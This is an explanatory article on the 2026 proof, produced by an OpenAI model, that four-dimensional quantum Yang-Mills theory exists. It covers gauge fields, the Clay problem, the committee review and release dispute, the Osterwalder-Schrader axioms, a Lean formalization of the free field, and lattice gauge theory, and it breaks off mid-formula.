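# How OpenAI's 2026 proof constructs four-dimensional quantum Yang-Mills theory

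## Yang-Mills theory and the question of its existence

Yang-Mills theory is a theory of forces in which fields with an internal symmetry play the role that electric and magnetic fields play in electromagnetism. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed it in 1954, and versions of it now describe every known fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have calculated with its quantum form for about half a century, but until 2026 nobody had proved that the quantum theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime, meaning that a well-defined mathematical object has the properties physicists ascribe to the theory. On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found such a proof. The result settles the first half of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The second half, which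 concerns the masses of the theory's particles, remains open.

### Gauge fields and the Yang-Mills action

A field assigns one or more numbers to every point of space and time. In electromagnetism the basic field is the potential A, which has four components at each point, one for each direction of spacetime. The electric and magnetic fields come from how A changes from point to point, and many potentials give the same electric and magnetic fields.

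This redundancy has a geometric explanation. The quantum wave of an electron has a phase at each point, which is an angle with no preferred zero, so the zero can be chosen separately at every point. Comparing the angles at two nearby points then requires a rule for carrying an angle from one to the other, and A is that rule. Physicists call A a gauge field and a new choice of zeros a gauge transformation. Only quantities that stay the same under every gauge transformation have physical meaning, and these are called gauge-invariant observables.

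A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. Rotations of an angle form the group U(1). In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Clay problem, Jaffe and Witten explain that Yang-Mills theory replaces the U(1) of Maxwell's theory with another compact group G. The standard examples are SU(2) and SU(3), the groups of two-by-two and three-by-three complex matrices that preserve lengths and have determinant 1. A short list of complex numbers replaces the single phase, and the gauge field becomes a rule for turning that list as one moves from point to point. "Compact" means that the transformations form a closed and bounded space, as the rotations of a circle do, so the group has a finite total volume and one can average over it.

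In SU(2) and SU(3), unlike in U(1), the order of the transformations matters. A book given a quarter-turn about a vertical axis and then a quarter-turn about a horizontal one ends up in a different position than if the turns are made in the opposite order. SU(2) is closely related to the group of rotations in three dimensions. U(1) transformations are like rotations about a single axis, which always commute.

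The effect shows up in the field strength. Carry the list of numbers around a tiny square, using the gauge field at each step, and compare the result with the list at the start. The mismatch, per unit of area, is the field strength F, also called the curvature. For a square with sides in the directions μ and ν it is

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + [A_μ, A_ν],

where ∂_μ is the rate of change in the direction μ and the bracket stands for A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ. Jaffe and Witten write the same formula compactly as F = dA + A∧A. For U(1) the bracket vanishes and F is just the electric and magnetic field. From F one forms the Yang-Mills action, a single number for the whole history of the field:

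S(A) = (1/4g²) ∫ Tr F∧∗F.

We compute S by squaring the field strength at each point, taking the trace Tr to get a gauge-invariant number, and integrating over all of spacetime. The constant g is the coupling. A classical field obeys the equations that make S stationary, meaning that a small change in A leaves S unchanged to first order.

Multiplying out the square shows why the field interacts with itself. For light, every term contains exactly two powers of A, so the equations are linear and the sum of two solutions is again a solution. This is why two torch beams can cross without affecting each other. For a non-commuting group, the bracket adds terms with three and four powers of A, which make the equations nonlinear, and waves of the field scatter off one another. In particle terms, the photon has no electric charge, whereas the gluon, the particle of the SU(3) field, carries the kind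 of charge to which the field couples. After a rescaling of A, the cubic terms have a factor of g and the quartic terms a factor of g², so g measures the strength of this self-interaction.

Classical Yang-Mills waves are massless and travel at the speed of light. Jaffe and Witten recall that this was once a serious obstacle to using the theory for the nuclear forces, which have a short range. For the strong nuclear force, a property of the quantum theory called asymptotic freedom overcame this obstacle. The interaction weakens at short distances, where the quantum field behaves much like the classical one, but at long distances the classical theory does not show how the quantum field behaves. Asymptotic freedom made possible quantum chromodynamics (QCD), in which an SU(3) gauge field acts on quarks. Pure Yang-Mills theory leaves out the quarks and all other matter. It is still an interacting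 theory, because the gauge field interacts with itself.

### An average over all fields

The quantum theory adds up contributions from every configuration of A, instead of following a single history of the field. This sum is called the path integral. In real time each configuration has the weight exp(iS), in units where Planck's constant is 1. This weight is a complex number of absolute value 1, so the sum depends on delicate cancellations. Physicists usually avoid this problem by substituting an imaginary time, t = −iτ. The minus sign that distinguishes time from space in relativity then disappears, τ behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the weight becomes the positive number exp(−S). A theory in this form is called Euclidean. Jaffe and Witten credit Kurt Symanzik with interpreting it as statistical mechanics, in which configurations occur at random and those with a large action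 are rare.

The quantities of interest are correlation functions, the averages of products of observables at several points:

⟨O₁(x₁)…Oₙ(xₙ)⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O₁(x₁)…Oₙ(xₙ) exp(−S(A)) DA.

Here DA stands for "sum over all configurations with equal prior weight", and Z is the same integral without the observables. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A typical observable is the trace of a product of two field strengths at a point. If the correlation between its fluctuations at two distant points is of order exp(−mr), where r is the distance between them, then the lightest state the observable can create has mass m. If the correlation functions satisfy the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms, one can recover a quantum theory in real time from them.

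The formula defines nothing if taken literally in the continuum. DA should be the counterpart of length, area and volume for the space of all fields, a measure that gives every region a size and does not change when the region is shifted. Such a measure exists for finitely many variables, but no useful one exists for infinitely many. A ball in an infinite-dimensional space has room for infinitely many separate balls of a quarter of its radius, which must all have the same size because they are shifted copies of each other. So either the small balls have size zero or the large ball has infinite size, and one cannot take an average in either case.

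Although DA has no meaning alone, its product with exp(−S) does in Maxwell's theory. The action is quadratic, so once the gauge redundancy is removed, the product becomes a Gaussian measure, a bell curve in infinitely many dimensions. But a typical field under this measure is so rough that it has no value at a point, only averages over small regions. In four dimensions the correlation of A(x) with A(y) grows like 1/|x−y|² as the points approach each other, so the average of A² at a single point is infinite. The Yang-Mills action contains third and fourth powers of A at a single point, so for fields this rough the action is undefined, and so is exp(−S).

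Physicists therefore begin with cutoffs. They discard all variation of the field below some shortest length a and enclose the system in a box of finite size. The first cutoff is most commonly imposed by replacing spacetime with a grid. A grid with 32 points a side has about a million points, and an SU(3) field on it has roughly 34 million variables, so the integral over the field is an ordinary finite-dimensional integral. To get back to the continuum, physicists let a shrink to zero, adjusting the coupling g so that predictions at a fixed physical distance converge, and they also let the box grow. Existence of the theory means that the correlation functions converge as the cutoffs are removed, that their limits satisfy the axioms, and that the limit is non-trivial. The last condition is included because the interaction could vanish in the limit, leaving a field whose waves pass through each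 other as light waves do.

Physicists calculated successfully for half a century without a proof that the theory exists, mostly because no calculation needs the limit itself. At short distances, asymptotic freedom makes the coupling small, so physicists can expand the correlation functions in powers of g and keep the first few terms. As far as anyone knows, the full series does not define the theory, but its early terms agree well with what particle colliders measure. At longer distances, physicists estimate the integral by computer on grids of several spacings and extrapolate. In both cases, the error from the cutoff only has to be small compared with the precision required. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a 2026 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, describes these methods as well-tested approximations and simulation techniques, but adds that physicists would have had no ironclad proof to fall back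 on if a case had been contested enough to need one.

Jaffe and Witten wrote that four-dimensional quantum gauge theory lacked both a complete example and a precise definition. Anyone who proves that the theory exists must therefore also choose what "exists" means, and others may reject that choice, which matters for judging the 2026 proof. For this reason, 4gravitons had expected Yang-Mills to resist AI, describing it as partly a social problem of persuading people that a given approach is adequate.

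### The two halves of the Clay problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its prize problems in Paris in 2000. The one on Yang-Mills theory asks for two things, for every compact simple gauge group G. ("Simple" means roughly that G does not split into smaller independent symmetries. SU(2) and SU(3) qualify, and the U(1) of electromagnetism does not.)

The first is to prove that a non-trivial quantum Yang-Mills theory exists on four-dimensional spacetime and satisfies axioms at least as strong as the established ones. In their discussion of the problem, Jaffe and Witten say the theory should also have a local quantum field for each gauge-invariant polynomial in the curvature, and that its correlation functions should agree at short distances with the predictions of asymptotic freedom. Without some requirement of this kind, a proof might produce a consistent quantum field theory unrelated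 to Yang-Mills theory. When Jaffe and Witten wrote, mathematicians had built interacting theories in two and three spacetime dimensions, but knew of no non-trivial relativistic theory in four that satisfied any reasonable set of axioms.

The second is the mass gap. The vacuum has zero energy, and the theory has a mass gap if, for some Δ > 0, no state has an energy strictly between zero and Δ. In the Euclidean theory, the gap appears as the exponential fall-off of correlations described above. A mass gap would explain why a force whose classical waves are massless has a short range. Computer simulations strongly support the gap, but the 2026 proof does not establish it, so 4gravitons calls existence just the first step of the Clay problem.

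### Announcement, review and release

OpenAI's model produced a first proof in September 2026, and in October a formal version passed a check in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every logical step. On 26 October OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* made the result public, together with a result in harmonic analysis and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. The physics claim went beyond pure Yang-Mills theory to cover QCD and "completions of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles and forces other than gravity. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, describes the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory as a subproblem of that larger result. OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside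 experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand them.

For Yang-Mills theory, OpenAI approached David Gross of KITP, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of asymptotic freedom. Gross formed a shepherding committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, and the committee decided to check the proof before letting anyone else see it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They gave a positive assessment of the pure Yang-Mills result on 10 November. The Lean proof appeared on GitHub that day, though one part was still missing, according to Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens,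 la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The missing part was the 1,147-page written proof, which Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, noted was still unreleased two days later. On 25 November the committee released everything else it held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of.

The month-long delay annoyed many people. The most prominent objection came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid, independent scholars who include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. Edward Witten is also a member, so the two people who wrote the Clay problem description were on opposite sides of the dispute. In September, AGMAI had drawn on more than 600 replies from mathematicians to set out how AI companies should publish their results in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*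 (2026). It had also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The day after the announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon an extract from the group's new statement. The group argued that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting because the Lean formalization was unfinished. Since the formalization was now complete, the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

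Priority was also at stake. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had posted unfinished work on the same problem. 4gravitons reports that, by OpenAI's rough timeline, its result came before that posting. Outsiders could not compare the two while OpenAI kept its proof private.

The committee defended itself in a fourth statement, which Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) issued under the same title with the release of 25 November. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, and OpenAI had brought them an important claim that was unexpected and unsolicited, so they thought they had a duty to check it first. The check also found problems that Lean could not. Lean can verify that a formal proof is valid, but not that the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory,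 although the construction passed the stronger tests that the committee then devised. The submission had also not properly credited the earlier work it rests on. The committee concluded that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, and compared it with the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds submissions while moderators look at them.

This is a good answer to the claim that a finished Lean check left nothing to wait for, but a weaker one to the demand for equal access. The committee's experience shows that expert review was needed, but not that it had to come before release. Mathematicians who had the files might have noticed the weak theorem and the missing credit just as soon. The committee itself conceded part of this point. It wrote that a group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it, and that it will release what it receives without delay until physicists have discussed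 the matter openly, preferably under a professional society.

The Clay Mathematics Institute defended the unhurried pace of its prize evaluations in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It repeated that its rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

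## The axioms for a quantum field theory

The Clay problem asks for a Yang-Mills theory with properties at least as strong as those in two established lists of axioms. Lars Gårding and Arthur Wightman wrote the first list, for quantum fields in real time. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader wrote the second, for correlation functions in imaginary time, which they published in 1973 and corrected in 1975. A construction that starts from the path integral produces correlation functions in imaginary time, so the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms are the natural ones to check. If they hold, a reconstruction theorem turns the correlation functions into a theory that satisfies the Wightman axioms.

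### The Wightman axioms

A state of a quantum system is a vector in a Hilbert space, a space of possibly infinite dimension with an inner product that gives its vectors lengths and angles. Probabilities come from squared lengths, so no vector may have a negative squared length. Observable quantities, including the fields, are operators, which turn one vector into another. The Wightman axioms require the following:

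- The translations, rotations and changes of velocity of special relativity act on the states without altering inner products, and the fields transform to match.
- No state has negative energy. Since this must hold for every observer, the energy is also at least as large as the momentum, in units where the speed of light is 1.
- There is exactly one vacuum, a state that looks the same to all observers. The vector Ω that represents it is unique up to a phase.
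- Field operators commute if no light signal can connect the points at which they act, so a measurement at one point cannot affect a measurement at the other.
- A field has a meaning only after averaging over a region with a smooth weight, called a test function.

One can also state these requirements in terms of the correlation functions ⟨Ω, φ(x₁)…φ(xₙ)Ω⟩, known as Wightman functions. *Distributions in CFT II. Minkowski Space* (Kravchuk, Qiao and Rychkov, 2021) reviews this version and Wightman's theorem that it is equivalent to the operator version. Wightman functions are awkward to construct directly because they can be singular even at distinct points, for instance when a light ray connects two of them. In general they are only distributions, which give a number when integrated against a test function. In imaginary time there are no light rays, and the correlation functions are ordinary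 smooth functions as long as no two points coincide.

### The Osterwalder-Schrader axioms

The axioms are simplest for a scalar field φ, which has a single real value at each point instead of the several components of a gauge field. Its Euclidean correlation function at n different points is Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⟨φ(x₁)…φ(xₙ)⟩.

Regularity limits how fast the correlation functions can grow. In the form that Kravchuk and colleagues use,

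|Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)| ≤ C(1 + M)^p,

where M is the largest of all the distances |xᵢ − xⱼ| and their inverses, and the constants C and p may depend on n. The correlation functions may therefore blow up as two points meet, but no faster than some power of the distance. In real time, a bound of this type is what makes the Wightman functions distributions, although the bound above turned out to be too weak to guarantee this.

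Euclidean covariance means that only the relative positions of the points matter:

Sₙ(Rx₁ + a, …, Rxₙ + a) = Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

for every rotation R of four-dimensional space and every shift a. For a field with several components, R also mixes the components. This axiom provides the symmetry of special relativity. A rotation by an angle α that mixes τ with a direction of space involves cos α and sin α. If α is imaginary these become the hyperbolic functions in the formula for a change of velocity, and the rotation becomes exactly that change.

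For reflection positivity, let θ be the reflection that reverses the sign of τ. Choose test functions f₀, f₁, …, f_N, where fₙ depends on n points and vanishes unless 0 < τ₁ < … < τₙ. Then

Σₙ,ₘ ∫ f̄ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) fₘ(y₁, …, yₘ) Sₙ₊ₘ(θxₙ, …, θx₁, y₁, …, yₘ) dx dy ≥ 0,

where the bar is complex conjugation. In other words, take any observable A built from the field at positive times. Let θA be its complex conjugate with all times reversed. The axiom is that ⟨θA·A⟩ ≥ 0 for every such A. This provides the Hilbert space. The squared length of a quantum state pairs the state with its complex conjugate, and conjugating a complex time t − iτ reverses the sign of τ, so the Euclidean version of a squared length must pair A with its mirror image.

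Symmetry means that the order of the points does not matter:

Sₙ(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) = Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

for every permutation π. It leads to locality. In real time the order of the operators normally does matter, and different orders correspond to approaching real time from different directions in the complex plane. When no light signal can connect two points, both approaches reach the same value of the same function, so the two operators commute.

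Clustering is the requirement that distant groups of points become independent:

Sₙ₊ₘ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁ + λa, …, yₘ + λa) → Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) Sₘ(y₁, …, yₘ) as λ → ∞,

where a is a direction in space. Osterwalder and Schrader state this for averages over test functions. Clustering makes the vacuum unique. If there were two vacua, an average over both would correlate measurements at any distance, because each measurement would carry information about which vacuum the system is in. The axiom sets no rate for the approach to independence, whereas a mass gap would make it exponential.

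### A worked example of reflection positivity

The simplest example has time but no space, so that the "field" is a single number q(τ) that fluctuates. For a quantum harmonic oscillator of frequency m, the Euclidean correlation ⟨q(s)q(t)⟩ is C(s − t), where

C(t) = exp(−m|t|)/(2m).

Choose positive times t₁, …, tₙ and real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, and let A = Σ cᵢq(tᵢ). The reflected observable is θA = Σ cᵢq(−tᵢ). The time between −tᵢ and tⱼ is tᵢ + tⱼ, so

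⟨θA·A⟩ = Σᵢ,ⱼ cᵢcⱼ C(tᵢ + tⱼ) = (1/2m) Σᵢ,ⱼ cᵢ exp(−mtᵢ) cⱼ exp(−mtⱼ) = (1/2m) (Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−mtᵢ))².

A square divided by 2m cannot be negative. The calculation works because all the times are positive, so the absolute value can be dropped, and because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

The condition is stronger than it may look. Without the reflection, Σ cᵢcⱼC(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of A², which is never negative for any random quantity. Reflection positivity can fail for a perfectly good random process. Consider one with the correlation exp(−t²), and take the times 1/2 and 1 with coefficients 1 and −6. The reflected sum is

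exp(−1) − 12 exp(−2.25) + 36 exp(−4) ≈ −0.24,

so this process does not come from any quantum system.

The failure is easy to miss because exp(−t²) is positive everywhere. Physicists who study the correlations of confined particles often test for violations by looking for a change of sign. *Reconstructing propagators of confined particles in the presence of complex singularities* (2021) explains that a negative value proves a violation, but a positive correlation function can still violate the axiom, even when only two points are considered. The full axiom also relates correlation functions with different numbers of points. For example, it bounds the three-point function in terms of the two-point and four-point functions.

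### From correlation functions to a quantum theory

Reconstruction begins with an inner product. For observables A and B built from the field at positive times, define

(A, B) = ⟨θA·B⟩.

Reflection positivity gives (A, A) ≥ 0, so every observable has a length ‖A‖ = √(A, A).

Some nonzero observables have length zero. In the oscillator with m = 1, q(1) − e·q(2) is an example, because exp(−1) − e·exp(−2) = 0. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |(A, B)| ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, an observable of length zero has inner product zero with every other observable. One can therefore treat two observables as the same state whenever their difference has length zero. In the example, q(1) and e·q(2) represent the same state. Adding the limits of all convergent sequences of states completes the Hilbert space, in which the constant observable 1 represents the vacuum Ω.

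The Hamiltonian, the operator that measures energy, comes from translations in time. Let T_s move every time in an observable forward by s > 0. The times remain positive, so the result is again a state. Moving B forward by s has the same effect on (A, B) as moving A forward by s, because in both cases the gap between θA and B grows by s. Combining this with Cauchy-Schwarz gives

‖T_s A‖² = (A, T_2s A) ≤ ‖A‖ ‖T_2s A‖.

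Applying the same inequality to T_2s A, then to T_4s A and so on, leads after k steps to

‖T_s A‖ ≤ ‖A‖^(1 − 1/2^k) ‖T_r A‖^(1/2^k), with r = 2^k s.

By regularity, the length of T_r A grows no faster than a power of r, so the last factor tends to 1 or less as k grows. Hence ‖T_s A‖ ≤ ‖A‖, meaning that translations never lengthen a state. MathWorld's *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms* calls such a family of operators a contraction semigroup. By a general theorem, T_s can be written as exp(−sH), and since no state gets longer, H has no negative values, which is the positive-energy axiom. For the oscillator, T_s turns q(t) into q(t + s), which represents the same state multiplied by exp(−ms), so that state has energy m above the vacuum.

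Once H is known, exp(−itH) describes how states change in real time. The fields remain. For increasing times the Euclidean correlation functions have the form

Sₙ = (Ω, φ exp(−(τ₂ − τ₁)H) φ exp(−(τ₃ − τ₂)H) … φΩ),

where each φ acts at its own point of space. Because H is not negative, the exponentials still make sense when the time differences are complex numbers with positive real part. Letting the real parts shrink to zero gives functions of real time. For the oscillator, exp(−mτ)/(2m) becomes exp(−imt)/(2m), the correct quantum correlation. In a field theory the limits should be the Wightman functions, from which Wightman's theorem recovers the field operators.

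The error in the 1973 paper was in this last step, which required continuing all the time differences to complex values together and showing that the limits exist as distributions. The continuation proceeds in stages, each closer to real time. At each stage, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds a correlation function by others with more points, so a bound on the n-point function near real time depends on functions with arbitrarily many points. The original axioms did not limit how fast the bounds could grow as n increased.

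In 1975 Osterwalder and Schrader repaired the theorem with the linear growth condition,

|Sₙ(f)| ≤ α(n!)^β |f|_(sn),

where Sₙ(f) is the integral of Sₙ against f, and α, β and s are constants that do not depend on n. The norm |f|_k measures the size of f and its first k derivatives, with extra weight at large distances. The condition is called linear because the number of derivatives, sn, is proportional to n. With it, the Euclidean axioms imply all the Wightman axioms.

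According to *Euclidean Reconstruction in Quantum Field Theory*, Osterwalder and Schrader introduced the growth condition ad hoc, and it is sufficient but not known to be necessary, so the repaired theorem does not show that the two lists are equivalent. The condition can also be impossible to check. Kravchuk and colleagues could not derive it from the usual axioms for conformal field theories, which look the same at all length scales. They instead proved the Wightman axioms directly for correlation functions of up to four points. The condition is easier to check in a construction by path integral, where one can try to bound all the correlation functions at once.

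### What changes for a gauge field

The gauge field A cannot simply take the place of φ. Because exp(−S) gives the same weight to all potentials related by gauge transformations, ⟨A_μ(x)A_ν(y)⟩ has no useful value until one adopts a rule for choosing among them. Physicists call this fixing a gauge, and many convenient choices violate reflection positivity. In the Feynman gauge of Maxwell's theory,

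⟨A_μ(x)A_ν(y)⟩ = δ_μν/(4π²|x − y|²),

where δ_μν is 1 if μ = ν and 0 otherwise. A reflection in time reverses the time component of a vector as well as the time coordinate, so θA₀(x) = −A₀(θx). The distance between x and θx is 2τ, and therefore

⟨θA₀(x)·A₀(x)⟩ = −1/(16π²τ²).

The state that A₀ creates would have a negative squared length. This causes no problem in electromagnetism, because the unphysical states never contribute to a measurable quantity, but it means that the axioms should apply only to measurable quantities.

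One option is to use gauge-invariant observables at a point. A gauge transformation changes the field strength F into gFg⁻¹, where g is an element of the group, but leaves the trace of a product of field strengths unchanged. Tr F_μνF_ρσ(x) can therefore serve as a local field. It has several components, but the axioms and the reconstruction theorem otherwise apply to it as they do to φ. The result is a Wightman theory with fields at points, which is what Jaffe and Witten ask for.

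These fields are difficult to define. Like A², the square of the field strength F at a point is infinite until one subtracts the divergent part, and the subtraction can mix different products. Jaffe and Witten note that classical polynomials in F therefore have no natural one-to-one match with quantum fields. They expect a match only between whole spaces of polynomials and whole spaces of fields, once the polynomials are grouped by dimension, which is the power of inverse length in their units.

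The other option is the Wilson loop, named after the physicist Kenneth Wilson. The gauge field determines how a list of complex numbers changes when carried around a closed curve. A matrix U relates the final list to the initial one, and the Wilson loop is the trace of U. Changing the zeros at the starting point turns U into gUg⁻¹, which has the same trace. On a grid, a Wilson loop is the trace of a finite product of matrices. For the group SU(N), its absolute value never exceeds N, so it needs no subtraction. Wilson loops contain all the gauge-invariant information in the field, and large ones measure the force between two heavy quarks.

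The first steps of reconstruction work equally well for loops. Reflection defines an inner product on loops, which yields a Hilbert space, and translation in time then yields a Hamiltonian. The later steps need new formulations, because the standard axioms describe fields at points and a loop is spread over a curve. As the lattice spacing a shrinks, the average of a loop of length L also falls roughly like exp(−cL/a), where c depends on the coupling, so one must divide out this factor to get a non-zero continuum limit.

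For a smooth field, the Wilson loop around a small square of side ε in the μν plane differs from N by an amount proportional to ε⁴ Tr F_μν². In the quantum theory, fluctuations at the scale of the square swamp this term, so getting local fields from small loops is another version of the subtraction problem. A theory constructed only through Wilson loops would not yet answer the Clay problem as Jaffe and Witten pose it.

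With either choice, satisfying the axioms shows that something is a quantum field theory but not which one. A free scalar field, whose particles do not interact, satisfies every axiom on the Osterwalder-Schrader list. Douglas and colleagues on the shepherding committee found this weakness in OpenAI's first formal theorem.

### The free field in Lean

*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to construct that free scalar field, with mass m > 0 in four dimensions, and to prove that it satisfies the axioms. It is the first known formalization of constructive quantum field theory, the branch of mathematics that proves such theories exist. Michael Douglas, who led the project with Sarah Hoback, later joined the shepherding committee.

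The team used a version of the axioms by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, which starts from a probability measure μ on field configurations. A single function contains all the correlation functions:

S(f) = ∫ exp(iφ(f)) dμ,

where φ(f) is the field averaged with the test function f. Differentiating S(f) brings down factors of φ. Symmetry needs no separate axiom, since the order of the factors under the integral is irrelevant. Regularity becomes the bound |S(f)| ≤ exp[c(‖f‖₁ + ‖f‖ₚᵖ)] for some p between 1 and 2, where ‖f‖ₚᵖ is the integral of |f|ᵖ. This controls every correlation function together, and the Glimm-Jaffe axioms are strong enough for reconstruction. In place of clustering there is ergodicity, the requirement that the average of an observable over a long time equals its average over μ.

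For the free field, S(f) = exp(−C(f, f)/2), where C(f, f) is the two-point correlation averaged with f at both points. The proof of reflection positivity extends the oscillator example, because a free field is a collection of independent oscillators, one for each momentum k, with frequency ω = √(k² + m²). The single square in that example becomes an integral of squares, each divided by ω, according to the project's page in the Lean package index (Reservoir, *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms for the Gaussian Free Field*, 2026). This proves reflection positivity for the two-point function. To extend the result to S(f), the team used Schur's theorem that multiplying two positive matrices entry by entry gives another positive matrix. Taking the exponential of each entry therefore preserves positivity too.

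The first release assumed three theorems without proof. The first was Minlos' theorem, which guarantees that a suitable function S(f) comes from a probability measure. The second was that the space of test functions is nuclear, a technical property that Minlos' theorem requires. The third was Goursat's theorem, a basic result in complex analysis. *Formalization of quantum field theory* (Douglas, 2026) announced this version on 9 February and estimated that it took just over one person-year, about ten times faster than earlier projects of its kind. The team and other Lean users later proved the first two assumptions and removed the need for the third. By August the project covered every dimension from two upwards, in about 25,500 lines of Lean with nothing assumed.

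Several definitions, including some of the axioms, were wrong at first. The team had defined the two-point function of the free field as physicists do, as the integral over all momenta k of 1/(k² + m²) times an oscillating factor. Ron Nissim, a mathematician who joined later, noticed that this integral converges only if its parts are added in a particular order, and that in some contexts it could even be interpreted as zero. The definition now uses an explicit formula instead.

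The theorem covers only the Euclidean side. In March 2026 the team still listed the reconstruction theorem and interacting theories in two dimensions as next steps. In their paper, they placed four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory among the theories whose formulations are "far beyond present-day mathematical physics". OpenAI's model produced its first proof six months later.

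## Yang-Mills theory on a lattice

OpenAI's construction starts from a version of Yang-Mills theory in which a grid of points replaces spacetime. Wilson introduced this version in *Confinement of quarks* (1974), where he used it to explain why free quarks do not appear. Franz Wegner had studied gauge symmetry on a lattice in 1971, as an extension of the Ising model of magnets, and Alexander Polyakov worked on the idea in 1974 without publishing it, according to the textbook chapter *Gauge fields on a lattice*. Michael Creutz, in the textbook chapter *Lattices*, calls the grid a mathematical trick, a cutoff that physicists must remove before extracting any physics. With the grid in place, every average in the theory is an ordinary integral, and gauge symmetry holds exactly.

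### The Wilson action

Wilson put a gauge field on a grid by storing the rule for carrying a list of complex numbers from one point to the next, instead of the potential A_μ(x). The more obvious method, storing the potential at every site and replacing derivatives with differences, breaks gauge symmetry for a non-commuting group, because the symmetry relies on the product rule for derivatives, which differences obey only approximately.

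The lattice is a four-dimensional grid with spacing a. For each link between neighbouring sites x and y, a matrix U(x, y) from the group G carries the list along the link. Reversing the direction inverts the matrix, so U(y, x) = U(x, y)⁻¹. For a smooth potential, the matrix on the link that leaves x in the direction μ is exp(aA_μ(x)).

The smallest closed path is a square of four links, called a plaquette. If its corners are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, the product around it is

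U_p = U(x₁, x₂) U(x₂, x₃) U(x₃, x₄) U(x₄, x₁),

and the Wilson action is

S(U) = (2/g²) Σ_p Re Tr(1 − U_p),

where Re is the real part, 1 is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all plaquettes. In *Lattice gauge theory*, Creutz motivates the use of squares by noting that the field strength is a generalised curl of the potential, which suggests integrating the potential around small closed paths. For U(1) the product is a phase exp(iθ), and each plaquette contributes 1 − cos θ. When θ is small this is about θ²/2, half the square of the flux through the plaquette.

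For a non-commuting group, the link with the Yang-Mills action comes from the Baker-Campbell-Hausdorff formula,

exp(B) exp(C) = exp(B + C + ½[B, C] + …).

Chatterjee (2018), in *Yang-Mills for probabilists*, applies it to the four matrices around a plaquette in the μν plane. Opposite sides nearly cancel, so the exponents add up to a²(∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ), and the commutators contribute a²[A_μ, A_ν]. To leading order, therefore, U_p = exp(a²F_μν). The matrix F_μν equals minus its own conjugate transpose, so its trace is imaginary and the term of order a² drops out of the real part. This leaves

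Re Tr(1 − U_p) = −(a⁴/2) Tr F_μν² + O(a⁵).

The right-hand side is positive for small a, because the square of such a matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Since a⁴ is the volume of one cell of the grid, the sum over plaquettes becomes an integral over spacetime, and S(U) tends to

−(1/2g²) ∫ Σ_μν Tr F_μν² dx.

This is the Yang-Mills action in the normalisation of g that is standard in lattice work.

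Other actions besides Wilson's also have this limit. Chatterjee notes in *The leading term of the Yang-Mills free energy* (2016) that Wilson's action needs its particular form to preserve gauge invariance, but that other actions are also gauge invariant, such as the Villain action, which uses the heat equation on the group.

The calculation above assumes that the potential is smooth. Lin's notes on a course by Chatterjee, *STATS 369* (2025), give a complete proof for smooth potentials that vanish outside a bounded region. But rough fields dominate the path integral. For Brownian motion, a standard argument for Gaussian measures leads from smooth paths to typical ones. Lin points out that this argument fails here because the Yang-Mills measure is not Gaussian. The classical limit therefore shows that the action is a sensible choice, but not that the quantum averages converge.

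### Averages as ordinary integrals

The meaningless symbol DA now has a well-defined replacement. Every compact group has exactly one way of assigning volumes to its regions such that the total is 1 and multiplying a region by a fixed group element does not change its volume. This is the Haar measure. For U(1) it is the uniform distribution over angles. The matrices in SU(2) correspond to the points of the unit sphere in four-dimensional space, and their Haar measure is the surface area of that sphere, divided by the total. On the lattice, the average of an observable O is

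⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(U) exp(−S(U)) ∏ dU,

with one Haar measure dU for each link.

A box with L sites along each side and opposite faces joined has 4L⁴ links and 6L⁴ plaquettes. For SU(N), each plaquette contributes between 0 and 2N to the sum in the action, so the weight exp(−S) lies between exp(−24NL⁴/g²) and 1. Therefore Z is positive and at most 1, and every bounded observable has a finite average.

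A single SU(2) plaquette is small enough to work out by hand. Its four links have twelve variables between them. Because the Haar measure does not change under multiplication, one can replace the first matrix by the whole product U = U_p as the integration variable, and the other three matrices then integrate to 1. The eigenvalues of U are exp(iφ) and exp(−iφ), and the Haar measure gives the angle φ a density proportional to sin²φ. So

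⟨½ Tr U⟩ = ∫ cos φ sin²φ exp((4/g²) cos φ) dφ / ∫ sin²φ exp((4/g²) cos φ) dφ,

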